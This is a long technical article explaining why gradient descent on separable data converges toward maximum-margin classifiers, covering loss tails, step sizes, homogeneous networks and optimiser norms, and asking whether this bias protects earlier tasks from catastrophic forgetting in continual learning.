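# The bias of gradient descent toward maximum-margin solutions, and whether it protects earlier tasks from forgetting

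## Separable data, margins and forgetting

Gradient descent trains nearly all neural networks. It calculates how the error would change with each of the model's adjustable numbers, called weights, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Often many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, but gradient descent reliably ends near some of them and not others. Researchers call this preference the algorithm's implicit bias, because it comes from the training procedure and not from any term in the error function. They understand it best for a linear classifier trained on data that it can sort without mistakes. In that case, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin (or max-margin) solution, the classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

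That result concerns one fixed dataset. But developers often train a model on several datasets in turn, and training on a new one tends to worsen performance on the old ones. If gradient descent moves toward one well-defined solution, perhaps this bias also preserves performance on earlier tasks, without stored data or any added mechanism. To determine whether it does, we need a few definitions, most of which can be illustrated in two dimensions.

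### Linear classifiers and the margin

A linear classifier consists of a weight vector w with one number for each input feature. It computes a score for an input x, the inner product w·x, and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. If y is the true label, the prediction is correct exactly when y(w·x) is positive. Inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is a line through the origin in two dimensions and a hyperplane through the origin in more. Adding a feature that always equals 1 gives the score a constant offset, so the boundary need not pass through the origin. Labelled data are separable if some w makes y(w·x) positive for every example.

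In a two-dimensional dataset with positive examples at (1, 2) and (3, 4) and a negative example at (−2, −1), infinitely many lines separate the positives from the negative. Two of them are the vertical axis and the diagonal y = −x. The diagonal is safer because its nearest examples, (1, 2) and (−2, −1), are both about 2.12 away, while the vertical axis is only 1 away from (1, 2). No other line through the origin stays as far from its nearest example as the diagonal does.

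That distance is the margin. It equals the smallest value of label times score over the training examples, divided by the norm ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector. We divide by the norm because multiplying w by ten multiplies every score by ten without moving the line. The examples nearest the best boundary, here (1, 2) and (−2, −1), are the support vectors. They alone determine the max-margin solution, so removing the point at (3, 4) would leave the diagonal as the best line.

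Sutherland (2025), in *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, turns the search for the largest margin into a tidier problem. Since the length of w is free, choose it so that the nearest example has a label times score of exactly 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and the largest margin belongs to the shortest w:

minimise ‖w‖ subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example (x, y).

In the drawing, the max-margin solution is w = (1/3, 1/3), which has a norm of about 0.47 and therefore a margin of about 2.12. The feasible set is the set of all weight vectors that satisfy the constraints. In a separate plot with the two weights as axes, this set is a wedge that opens away from the origin, and the max-margin solution is its tip.

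### Why the weights never stop growing

Gradient descent cannot directly minimise the number of mistakes, because that number does not change when the weights move slightly. Training therefore minimises a smooth loss. Let z be the label times the score. The logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−z)), and the exponential loss is e^(−z). Both are large for a confident mistake and fall towards zero as z grows, without reaching it. For large z, the two losses are nearly equal.

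On separable data, this shape means that no finite setting of the weights minimises the loss. The solution w = (1/3, 1/3) gives each of the two support vectors a logistic loss of about 0.31. A vector ten times as long describes the same line and makes the same predictions, but its loss on each is about 0.00005, and lengthening it further always lowers the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) give a short proof that there is no finite minimum in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. At every point in weight space, the slope of the loss along any vector that separates the data is a sum of negative terms, one for each example, so it cannot be zero. Gradient descent with a small enough step size therefore drives the loss to zero and the norm of the weights to infinity.

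The weights therefore do not converge to a point, but they can converge in direction, meaning that w/‖w‖ approaches a fixed vector while ‖w‖ grows without limit. Only the direction affects the predicted label, which depends on the sign of the score. Soudry and colleagues proved that, from any starting point, the weights converge to the direction of the max-margin solution. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as growth in the norm combined with a slow rotation towards the max-margin separator.

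The words "from any starting point" matter for forgetting, and a comparison with regression shows why. In linear regression with the squared loss and more weights than examples, exact fits exist at finite weights, and gradient descent that converges to one of them reaches the fit closest to where it began, as Sutherland notes. The starting point leaves a permanent mark. With the logistic loss, any finite starting point shrinks to nothing beside a vector that grows for ever. When training moves on to a new task, the starting point is precisely what the earlier tasks have left behind. (Real training stops after a finite time, so the erasure need not be complete.)

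Modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit their training data in many different ways. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes the linear case. When the inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many directions label a separable training set correctly, but only some of them work well on new inputs. Low training loss is not enough to identify those directions, so whether training finds one depends on the algorithm's bias.

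### Training on one task after another

In continual learning, a model trains on a sequence of tasks, starting each from the weights the previous one left, with access only to the current task's data. In the linear theory, a task is a dataset of inputs with labels +1 and −1. Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of performance on earlier tasks that often follows training on a new one. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment by McCloskey and Cohen (1989) in which a network that had mastered the 17 sums containing a one was then trained on the sums containing a two. Its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials, and to zero by the fifteenth.

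A network that forgets an earlier task usually has enough capacity for both tasks. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that the same network can learn both if training interleaves their examples. Weights that serve both tasks therefore exist, but sequential training either fails to find them or moves away from them. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception in small language models trained on so much text that they have little capacity left. These models cannot absorb new material without overwriting some of the old.

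Theorists who assume that one classifier can get every task entirely right call the tasks jointly separable. This means that the feasible sets of all the tasks have a point in common. It is a stronger condition than separability of each task alone. For example, if one task labels the point (1, 0) positive and another labels it negative, a classifier can easily fit either task but not both. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, regard the assumption as reasonable for overparameterised models. Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, consider it much milder for deep networks than for linear models, because a sufficiently expressive network can fit any finite dataset under general conditions. However, even a network with unlimited capacity cannot fit directly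 contradictory labels unless the input also indicates which task it comes from.

The joint max-margin solution is the classifier with the largest margin on the pooled data of all the tasks. It can differ greatly from the solutions to the separate tasks. Suppose one task has a single positive example at (1, 2) and another has one at (1, −1). The max-margin direction for the first task is (1, 2), which misclassifies the second task's example. The direction for the second task is (1, −1), which misclassifies the first task's example. The joint max-margin solution, w = (1, 0), classifies both correctly. With more examples per task, the difference can be greater. In *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, Jung, Cho and Yun (2025) construct two tasks whose joint solution is not even a weighted combination of the two separate solutions.

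The order of the tasks also matters. In a cyclic order, the model goes through tasks 1 to M and then starts again. In a random order, each stage draws one of the M tasks with equal probability, regardless of earlier draws. Jung and colleagues give seasonal financial data and search engines that follow periodic events as examples of cyclic order, and self-driving cars that meet the same environments at random as an example of random order. Both settings differ from ordinary mini-batch training, where the model takes one step on each batch. Evron and colleagues let the model solve each task completely before the next one arrives, while Jung and colleagues give it a fixed number of gradient steps per task. In both orders, the learner can do without stored data only because its environment supplies the same examples again.

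### Two measures of forgetting

Evron and colleagues measure forgetting with the squared hinge loss. The hinge loss on an example is zero when label times score is at least 1, and otherwise equals the shortfall, 1 − y(w·x). Forgetting of an old task is the square of the largest shortfall among its examples:

F(w) = max over the task's examples of (max{0, 1 − y(w·x)})².

A value of zero means the weights still lie in the old task's feasible set, and any value below 1 means the classifier still gets every example of the task right. Schliserman and colleagues use the same quantity without the square. The threshold of 1 is meaningful only once the scale of the weights is fixed, because multiplying a correct classifier's weights by a large enough number reduces the value to zero. Evron and colleagues therefore apply the measure to the weights after dividing out their unlimited growth.

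Jung and colleagues instead define forgetting as the old task's current training loss minus its training loss when training on it ended. The difference is negative when training on later tasks has lowered the old task's loss, an effect called backward transfer.

Squared hinge loss and logistic loss can disagree about whether a model has forgotten an old task. If label times score on the task's only example drops from 3 to 1.5, the squared hinge loss stays at zero, while the logistic loss rises from about 0.05 to 0.20, which counts as forgetting. If the value drops from 3 to 0.5 instead, the squared hinge loss rises to 0.25 and the logistic loss rises by about 0.43, but the classifier is still correct, because the prediction flips only when the value falls below zero. A theorem that forgetting tends to zero therefore needs a definition of forgetting. Both losses are computed on training examples,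 so neither is the same as accuracy on new inputs.

### The claim in three strengths

Existing remedies for forgetting all have drawbacks. Replay mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. These examples usually come from storage, though Marek and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting in language models by using text the models had generated. Parameter regularisation penalises changes to the weights, usually more heavily for weights that mattered to earlier tasks, but it can make new tasks harder to learn. A third approach adds parameters for each new task and leaves the old ones unchanged. In the design that *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) describes, each task gets a full parallel column of network, so the model grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

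Protection from implicit bias would come free with ordinary training. The idea exists in three strengths, which are easy to run together and which need different evidence:

- (a) The starting point left by earlier tasks survives training on a new one, so that the model still carries what it needs for the old tasks.
- (b) Repeated passes over the tasks lead to a solution for all of them.
- (c) One pass through the tasks is enough.

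The max-margin theorem for a single dataset does not by itself support any of these claims. Taken literally, it counts against (a), because it implies that the starting point doesn't matter in the long run. Proving (b) would not prove (c), because a model may forget a good deal on the first pass and recover only when the old tasks return.

Most of the theory concerns (b), and it comes in two versions that describe training somewhat differently. Evron and colleagues penalize moving away from the previous task's weights and let the penalty's strength go to zero. This leads to a rule they call Sequential Max-Margin, which moves the weights to the nearest point of the new task's feasible set. Jung and colleagues use no penalty. A vanishing penalty and plain gradient descent lead to the same direction on a single task, but they may not on a sequence of tasks. Evron and colleagues warn that stopping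 early without a penalty can give different solutions from theirs, so a result for one version does not automatically hold for the other.

These papers prove where an idealised training process converges and, in some cases, how fast. They do not offer a finished method for preventing forgetting. Evron and colleagues write that they "do not propose repetitions as a training method". They aim to understand what repetition does when tasks happen to recur.

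## Why gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues gives both the final direction of the weights and a formula for the weights after t steps of gradient descent. The formula shows why the starting point stops mattering and that this takes a very long time.

### The theorem

To simplify the notation, we multiply every input by its label and call the result a signed example. The negative example at (−2, −1) from the earlier drawing becomes (2, 1). A classifier w gets a signed example x right exactly when w·x is positive. The drawing's three signed examples are (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 4), and the max-margin solution is still ŵ = (1/3, 1/3).

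The theorem requires separable data and a smooth loss that decreases towards zero without reaching it. The slope of the loss must also shrink like e^(−z) as the score z grows, a property called an exponential tail. The logistic loss satisfies all of this. (The exponential loss is too steep on bad mistakes to count as smooth everywhere, but the result still holds if the step size is small relative to the starting loss.) The step size must be constant and small enough that every step lowers the total loss. The starting point can be anything, and the loss need not even be convex. Under these conditions,

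w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where log is the natural logarithm, ŵ is the max-margin solution and ρ(t) is a remainder. For almost all datasets, the remainder stays bounded for ever. "Almost all" has its technical meaning here: if the examples come from a continuous distribution, the exceptions have probability zero. Even in the exceptional cases, ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, so it becomes negligible beside log t and the direction still converges to that of ŵ.

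The exceptions are datasets with a redundant support vector. Suppose the signed examples are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The max-margin solution is (1, 0), and both examples have a score of exactly 1, but the first alone determines the solution. The second example keeps pushing the second weight up, but more and more weakly, so that weight grows like log log t. If (1, 1) moves slightly left or right, the dataset is no longer an exception.

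If the classifier has a constant offset b, supplied by a feature that always equals 1, gradient descent treats b as one more weight and minimises ‖w‖² + b². The usual support vector machine, the classical method for finding max-margin classifiers, leaves b out of the norm, so the two boundaries can differ. Most classifiers choose among more than two classes, and Soudry and colleagues extend the theorem to K classes trained with cross-entropy, the standard generalisation of the logistic loss. Each class has its own weight vector, and together these vectors approach the set with the smallest combined norm for which the correct class outscores every other class by at least 1 on every example.

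### Why only the closest examples matter in the end

The proof first shows that every example's score goes to infinity. When gradient descent runs on a smooth loss with a small enough step size, the gradient tends to zero, and so does the slope of the loss along a separating vector. That slope is a sum of negative terms, one for each example, so every term must also tend to zero. This happens only if every score grows without limit.

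Next comes the exponential tail. For the exponential loss, one step moves the weights by η times

e^(−w·x₁) x₁ + e^(−w·x₂) x₂ + … + e^(−w·xₙ) xₙ,

where η is the step size. Each example pulls the weights towards itself with a strength that falls exponentially with its score. Suppose the weights in the drawing have reached s times ŵ. The two support vectors have a score of s and the point at (3, 4) has a score of 7s/3, so its coefficient is smaller than theirs by a factor of e^(−4s/3). At s = 1 that is about a quarter, but at s = 10 it is less than two millionths. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest scores supply practically all of the gradient.

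The weights at any time are the starting point plus all the updates so far. The total length of the updates is infinite, so the starting point and the early updates make up a vanishing share of it. What remains is a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. If we rescale the limiting direction so that the closest examples have a score of 1, we get

ŵ = α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 whenever ŵ·xᵢ > 1.

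These and the constraints are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the max-margin problem, the standard test for an optimum under inequality constraints. In the drawing, (1/3, 1/3) is 1/9 times (1, 2) plus 1/9 times (2, 1), and (3, 4) has weight zero.

A vector ŵ that passes this test has the smallest norm of all vectors that give every example a score of at least 1. Let v be any other such vector. Then v·ŵ is the sum of αᵢ(v·xᵢ), which is at least the sum of the αᵢ. The sum of the αᵢ equals ŵ·ŵ, because ŵ·xᵢ = 1 wherever αᵢ is positive. So v·ŵ ≥ ‖ŵ‖², which is impossible if v is shorter than ŵ.

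When the support vectors have a score of about g, each step of gradient descent raises g by an amount proportional to e^(−g). So e^g rises by a roughly constant amount per step. After t steps it is roughly proportional to t, which means g grows like log t.

This argument assumes that the direction has a limit, which the full proof must establish. Soudry and colleagues do this by substituting the formula into the update rule. In one step, ŵ log t grows by about ŵ/t, and this growth cancels the main part of the gradient. Outside the exceptional datasets, the remaining changes shrink faster than 1/t, fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

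### Squaring the number of steps to halve the distance

The formula implies that the training loss falls like 1/t, while the direction and the margin approach their limits only like 1/log t (with an extra factor of log log t for the direction on the exceptional datasets). The natural logarithm of a thousand is 6.9 and that of a million is 13.8. So if the distance to the max-margin direction follows this rate from step one thousand onward, it halves by step one million and halves again by step one trillion. The loss falls by a factor of a thousand over the first interval and by a factor of a million over the second.

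A dataset with one signed example, (1, 2), shows why the weights' direction converges slowly. Training uses the exponential loss with a step size of 0.2 and starts from (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the example. Every update is a multiple of (1, 2), so training adds to the part of the weights along (1, 2) and leaves the part along (2, −1) unchanged. The score after t steps is close to log t. After a thousand steps, the weights still point 36 degrees away from the max-margin direction. The angle is 20 degrees after a million steps and 10 degrees after a trillion.

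So in this example, the remainder ρ(t) always contains the full starting point, even as the weights outgrow it. This matters for claim (a), that what earlier tasks left behind survives training on a new one, because a large part of the starting point can still be there after any realistic number of steps. The theorem does not show whether that part helps with the old tasks.

Early training steps, like the starting point, can have a lasting effect on the weights. In *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, Ji and Telgarsky (2019) show that with a constant step size and the exponential loss, the distance to the max-margin direction shrinks like ln n/ln t for n training examples after t steps, and that no better bound holds for all datasets. Their hard case has one example at (0.1, 0) and the other n − 1 at (0.2, 0.2), all with the same label. Only the single example is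 a support vector, so the max-margin direction lies along the first axis. But early in training the many copies push the weights diagonally, and the displacement along the second axis eventually exceeds ln n − ln 2, which is about 6.2 for a thousand examples. Later training never reverses this displacement, because the support vector has no component along that axis.

### A vanishing penalty selects the same direction

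Before anyone had proved the result for gradient descent, statisticians knew a version of it without any training algorithm. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003), in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, added a penalty on the norm of the weights to the loss and asked what happens to the best solution as the penalty's strength λ goes to zero:

minimise (total loss of w) + λ‖w‖².

For each positive λ, this problem has a finite solution, which is not generally a max-margin classifier. As λ shrinks, the solution grows without limit, and its direction converges to the max-margin direction.

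We can fix the norm of the weights at a large value B and compare the losses of different directions. If a direction's smallest margin over the n training examples is m, its total exponential loss is at least e^(−Bm), from the closest example alone, and at most n·e^(−Bm). The max-margin direction, with margin γ, therefore has a loss of at most n·e^(−Bγ), which is lower than the loss of any direction whose margin falls short of γ by more than (ln n)/B. This gap shrinks as B grows, so the direction with the lowest loss must have a margin close to γ. Under gradient descent, the norm grows like ln t, where t is the number of steps, so the gap becomes (ln n)/(ln t) up to a constant, the same ratio as in Ji and Telgarsky's bound.

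The form of the penalty determines which margin is maximised in the limit. In later work on boosting, which combines many weak classifiers, Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (*Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*, 2004) instead capped the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Relaxing this cap leads to the classifier with the largest margin relative to that sum.

Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) proved in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* that, for any convex loss that decreases strictly to zero, gradient descent with small steps on separable data and the vanishing penalty converge to the same direction if either converges to one. The proof uses a basic property of gradient descent on convex functions: a step never moves the weights further from a point whose loss is no higher than the loss after the step. The lowest-loss solution of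 norm B is such a point as long as the weights have a norm below B. Gradient descent therefore never moves away from any of these solutions before the weights reach that solution's norm, which would be impossible if it were heading in a different direction.

The equivalence applies to a single dataset and a penalty that pulls the weights towards the origin. It therefore does not automatically extend to the penalty of Evron and colleagues, which pulls them towards a target that changes with every task.

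### Other loss functions

In the proof, the exponential tail of the loss makes distant examples negligible and determines the speed of convergence. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied losses with other tails in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Under some technical assumptions, including that the weights and gradients converge in direction, they found that gradient descent still converges to the max-margin direction if the slope of the loss eventually shrinks faster than any power of 1/z. It may not converge to that direction if the loss has a polynomial tail, such as 1/z.

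If we train on the three signed examples with a loss of 1/z, each example's contribution to the gradient is weighted by 1/z², where z is its score. When the support vectors have a score of s and the point at (3, 4) has a score of 7s/3, that point's weight is (3/7)² of theirs, or about 18%. This fraction doesn't depend on s, so the distant point keeps influencing the direction however large the scores grow. The limiting direction is about 46 degrees, compared with 45 degrees for the max-margin direction. If we replace the distant point with a hundred identical copies, the limit rotates to about 53 degrees, and its margin is 2.01 instead of the largest possible 2.12. Under the exponential loss, the copies slow convergence but leave the limit at 45 degrees.

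On larger datasets, gradient descent can fall far short of the maximum margin. For losses equal to z^(−b) at scores above 1, Ji, Dudík and colleagues constructed datasets whose largest margin stays constant as n grows, while the direction found by gradient descent has a margin proportional to n^(−1/(b+1)). With b = 1 and ten thousand examples, that margin is on the order of a hundredth. They also proved that if the inputs have length at most 1 and a limiting direction exists, its margin is at least γ²/(2n) for any loss in their class, so the limit always separates the data. A limit doesn't always exist, however. They built a convex, smooth, strictly decreasing loss that alternates between stretches of e^(−z) and stretches of 1/z, which makes the direction oscillate forever.

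The hinge loss is a different kind of exception. It reaches exactly zero once every score is at least 1, so gradient descent can stop at finite weights. Nacson and colleagues point out that the stopping point typically depends on the starting point and generally isn't the max-margin solution. However, the hinge loss does satisfy the condition of Rosset and colleagues for a vanishing penalty, so an explicit penalty, however weak, can produce a max-margin solution where plain gradient descent does not. The theorem of Ji, Dudík and colleagues does not apply to the hinge loss, because the loss stops decreasing.

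Nacson and colleagues found that a tail lighter than exponential can slow convergence to the maximum margin. It makes the gradient from distant examples vanish sooner, but also the gradient from the support vectors. If the slope shrinks like e^(−z²), the margin on some datasets approaches its limit only like 1/√(log t), so halving the gap means raising the number of steps to the fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion. Within the family they analysed, which also includes heavier tails, the exponential tail gives the best rate for constant step sizes. They say they have no intuitive explanation for this result.

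### Growing steps

Changing the step size is a better way to speed up convergence. With a constant step size, progress slows because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Nacson and colleagues divide the gradient by the current loss to cancel this shrinkage, then multiply the result by 1/√(t+1). For the exponential loss, the gap to the largest margin then shrinks as log t/√t instead of 1/log t.

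Ji and Telgarsky drop the factor of 1/√(t+1) and set the step size to one over the loss. The distance to the max-margin direction then shrinks like (ln n)/t, so halving it takes only twice as many steps. In the example that started at (2, −1), dividing the base step of 0.2 by the loss makes the score rise by exactly 1 per step. After a thousand steps the angle is 0.3 degrees, compared with 36 degrees for the constant step size.

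Ji and Telgarsky's proof tracks the coefficients of the examples instead of the weights. Under the exponential loss, the downhill direction is always a positive multiple of a weighted average of the signed examples. The shortest such average has length γ and points in the max-margin direction. In the drawing, it is the midpoint of (1, 2) and (2, 1), which is (1.5, 1.5) and has length 2.12. They show that gradient descent on the weights is also mirror descent, a well-known algorithm, searching for this shortest average. Dividing by the loss gives that search a constant step size.

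The step size grows exponentially because the loss falls exponentially. Ji and Telgarsky acknowledge that such schedules are rare in practice and may not carry over to deep learning. Ordinary training keeps the step size constant or reduces it, so the logarithmic rate is the relevant one.

### Stochastic gradients

The theorem assumes that each step uses the whole dataset, but most training uses a random batch at each step. On most problems, the noise from random batches keeps the weights moving around the minimum if the step size is constant. On separable data, this noise vanishes because each example's gradient shrinks to zero as its score grows. Soudry and colleagues repeated their two-dimensional experiment with stochastic gradients and saw a similar bias towards the max-margin direction, which later work proved. Wen, Wen and Teng (2026) report in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable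 Logistic Regression* that stochastic gradient descent also drives the loss to zero if its constant step size is small enough. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous update, did not change the bias in the two-dimensional experiment, though some other optimisers do change it.

### Large steps and oscillating loss

Neural networks often train with step sizes larger than the theorem allows. The loss then goes up and down from one step to the next but still falls over longer periods, a regime that researchers call the edge of stability. Logistic regression on separable data is the standard simple model of this regime. For the average logistic loss and inputs of length at most 1, the loss falls at every step if the constant step size is below 8, but may rise on some steps if the step size is above 8.

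The max-margin bias can survive large step sizes. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) summarises the earlier results. In 2023, Wu and colleagues proved that gradient descent with an arbitrarily large constant step size still converges to the max-margin direction, provided the data are not degenerate. In 2024, they showed that training has two phases. The loss may oscillate at first, for a number of steps at most proportional to the step size η, and then falls steadily, roughly like 1/(ηt), where t is the number of steps. Larger steps therefore make the second phase faster but could make the first one longer. With T steps in total and η proportional to T, the final loss is about 1/T², compared with 1/T for small steps.

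Crawshaw and Liu proved in 2026 that for two-dimensional data, the length of the first, oscillating phase has a bound that does not depend on η. They conjectured from their experiments that the same holds in every dimension. Wen and colleagues disproved the conjecture in October 2026. For n examples in d dimensions with a small enough margin, the worst-case length of the phase grows like log η to the power of the smaller of n − 2 and d − 2. With three examples in three dimensions, it grows like log η.

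In their construction, an example can score so high that it contributes almost nothing to the current update, while updates from the other examples gradually lower its score until it contributes again. This cannot happen in the plane. In the construction it can happen about log η times, where η is the step size, and each additional interacting example can multiply the count by another factor of log η. The loss can keep oscillating even after the classifier labels every example correctly. However, the construction uses a different dataset for each step size, so it does not show that any one dataset becomes steadily harder as η increases.

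The counterexample is mild, since a power of log η is far smaller than η. Gong and Li independently proved an upper bound of the same general form. With a step size of 1/ε, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a loss of ε is at most proportional to ln(1/ε) raised to a power p, which depends only on the margin and the rank of the data (the number of dimensions they span). When the margin is 0.1 and the rank is high, p exceeds 200, so the bound is useful only for extremely small ε and has little relevance to realistic training on such data. Wen and colleagues obtain a smaller exponent, at most the rank minus 2. Gradient descent can also avoid oscillating. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression*, a 2026 paper, proves that a simple schedule of increasing step sizes, fixed in advance, makes the loss fall exponentially without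 entering the unstable regime.

The results without a penalty require separable data. Gong and Li note that when no linear classifier can classify all the data correctly, gradient descent with large steps can settle into a cycle instead of reaching the minimum. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that gradient descent with large steps converges on separable data when a norm penalty keeps the minimum finite, so a finite minimum alone does not prevent convergence.

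Nearly all of these speed-ups concern the loss, and a low loss does not imply a nearly maximal margin. Suppose we train on the three signed examples with the average logistic loss, starting from zero with a step size of 20. At zero, all three examples have equal weight in the gradient, so the first step takes the weights to ten times the average of the examples, which is about (20, 23.3). Every score is then above 63 and the loss is around 10^(−28), but the weights point at 49 degrees instead of the maximum-margin direction of 45 degrees. The gradient is so small that the weights would need more than 10^25 further steps to turn noticeably. The theorem's limit is still correct, but this run would never get near it in practice. Dividing each step by the current loss would remove the stall, because the updates would no longer shrink with the gradient.

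## How the network and the optimiser change which margin is maximised

So far we have considered a linear classifier trained by gradient descent, with the margin measured in the Euclidean norm. A neural network's score is not a linear function of its weights, so the weights can converge to a direction that does not have the largest margin. Adam and Muon, two optimisers commonly used to train language models, can maximise a margin measured in a different norm.

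### The margin of a homogeneous network

Each hidden layer of a ReLU network computes weighted sums of its inputs and replaces the negative ones with zero. The last layer adds up the results to give the score. If the layers have no constant offsets, called bias terms, doubling all the weights of a network with L layers multiplies its score by 2^L. Such a network is homogeneous of order L. If θ is the vector of all its weights and Φ(θ; x) is its score, then Φ(cθ; x) = c^L Φ(θ; x) for every positive c. Its normalised margin is

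the smallest value of yΦ(θ; x) over the training examples, divided by ‖θ‖^L.

With L = 1, this is the margin of a linear classifier. As before, the weights with the largest margin are those with the smallest norm for which the label times the score is at least 1 on every example.

In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019), Lyu and Li showed what happens to this margin once the network has fitted its training data. For the exponential loss, they require the total loss to have fallen below 1. Every example is then classified correctly, because a misclassified one would alone contribute at least 1. For ReLU networks, they analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their result for ordinary steps requires a smooth network, which excludes ReLU.

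The normalised margin can dip briefly during training, but a smoothed version,

log(1/total loss) / ‖θ‖^L,

never falls. For N examples it differs from the normalised margin by at most (log N)/‖θ‖^L, which vanishes as the weights grow. To see why it never falls, split each movement of the weights into a part that lengthens θ and a part that turns it. Lengthening alone raises the scores in proportion to ‖θ‖^L, which is enough to keep the smoothed margin from falling. Turning lowers the loss without adding length, so it raises the smoothed margin.

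The margin cannot rise for ever, so the turning must become slow compared with the growth in length. The weights are then nearly parallel to the downhill direction of the loss. In the limit, after rescaling, they satisfy

θ = λ₁y₁∇Φ(θ; x₁) + … + λₙyₙ∇Φ(θ; xₙ),

where ∇Φ is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights, every λᵢ is at least zero, and λᵢ is positive only for the examples with the smallest label times score. These are the KKT conditions again. In a linear classifier the gradient of the score is the input itself, which gives the earlier formula. Lyu and Li proved that every limiting direction points to such a KKT point, and Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the direction does converge.

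The norm of the weights grows like (log t)^(1/L). At this rate, between step one thousand and step one million, the norm doubles in a linear classifier but rises by only 26% in a three-layer network. Lyu and Li also trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was still rising after 10,000 passes through the data, but had reached only about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012. The margin also rose in networks with bias terms, although the theorem does not cover them.

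### Why a KKT point can miss the largest margin

The KKT conditions guarantee the largest margin for a linear classifier but not for a network, because the network's constraints are not convex. Reaching a KKT point is like finding a flat point on a curve, which may not be the lowest point.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give a counterexample with two hidden neurons and two positive examples, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4). The score is

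v₁ max(0, w₁·x) + v₂ max(0, w₂·x).

Suppose the first neuron initially responds to both examples, with v₁ positive, and the second responds to neither. The second neuron then has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero and it never changes. The first must classify both examples alone. After rescaling, the weights approach w₁ = (0, 2) and v₁ = 2, with the second neuron at zero. Their squared norm is 8, so the normalised margin is 1/8. If each neuron classified one example, a squared norm of about 3.9 would be enough, and the margin would be about twice as large.

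The limit isn't even a local optimum. If the first neuron tilts slightly towards (1, 1/4), it can become shorter and still give that example a score of 1. A very small second neuron can then bring the other example's score back up to 1, and the total norm falls. Gradient flow never makes this improvement because the second neuron is switched off. Only about 0.6% of Gaussian initialisations meet the theorem's conditions on these two examples, but Vardi and colleagues also show that the limit can fall arbitrarily far short of the optimum if the two inputs point in nearly opposite directions.

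Fully connected networks without ReLU provably reach the largest margin at any depth. A two-layer fully connected ReLU network is guaranteed to reach at least a local optimum if, at the limit, every hidden neuron receives a non-zero input from every training example.

The counterexample matters for claim (a) because the starting point permanently affects the direction of the weights. A linear classifier converges to the same direction from every start, but here the limit depends on which neurons are active at the start, and in continual learning the earlier tasks determine that. So a network can keep a permanent trace of earlier training. The trace does not necessarily help with the earlier tasks, and in the counterexample it halves the margin.

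### A weak penalty and the best network

The result of Rosset and colleagues for a vanishing penalty extends to homogeneous networks. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) adds λ‖θ‖² to the logistic loss of such a network. As λ goes to zero, the normalised margin of the weights that minimise the sum approaches the largest possible, at any depth and width. As in the linear case, the weights with the lowest loss at a large fixed norm have a nearly maximal margin.

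This theorem is about the global minimum, which training may not find. For linear classifiers, gradient descent leads to the same direction as minimising the loss with a vanishing penalty. In the two-neuron network the directions can differ, because the penalised minimum uses both neurons, while gradient flow can leave one permanently unused. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent finds the global minimum in a polynomial number of steps, but their proof is for two-layer networks of infinite width and requires smoothness conditions that ReLU doesn't quite meet.

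Even when training finds the largest margin, the network's structure affects which classifier that is. Suppose a network multiplies each input feature by two weights in succession, aⱼ and then bⱼ, and adds up the results. Its output is a linear score with effective weights βⱼ = aⱼbⱼ. For a given βⱼ, the squared norm aⱼ² + bⱼ² is smallest when aⱼ and bⱼ have equal size, and it then equals 2|βⱼ|. Minimising the norm of the network's weights therefore minimises the sum of the |βⱼ|. For a single signed example at (2, 1), the max-margin solution is (2/5, 1/5) for an ordinary linear classifier and (1/2, 0) for this network, which ignores the second feature.

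### Steepest descent in other norms

An optimiser can change the norm directly. Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given Euclidean length. Steepest descent applies the same rule with length measured in any norm. If length means the largest absolute change in any weight (the max-norm), the best step is that of sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If length means the sum of the absolute changes, the best step changes only the weight with the largest gradient.

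Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved that steepest descent on separable data maximises the margin measured in the same norm that defines the descent. The result holds for any norm and any starting point, provided the loss is exponential and the step sizes are suitably bounded.

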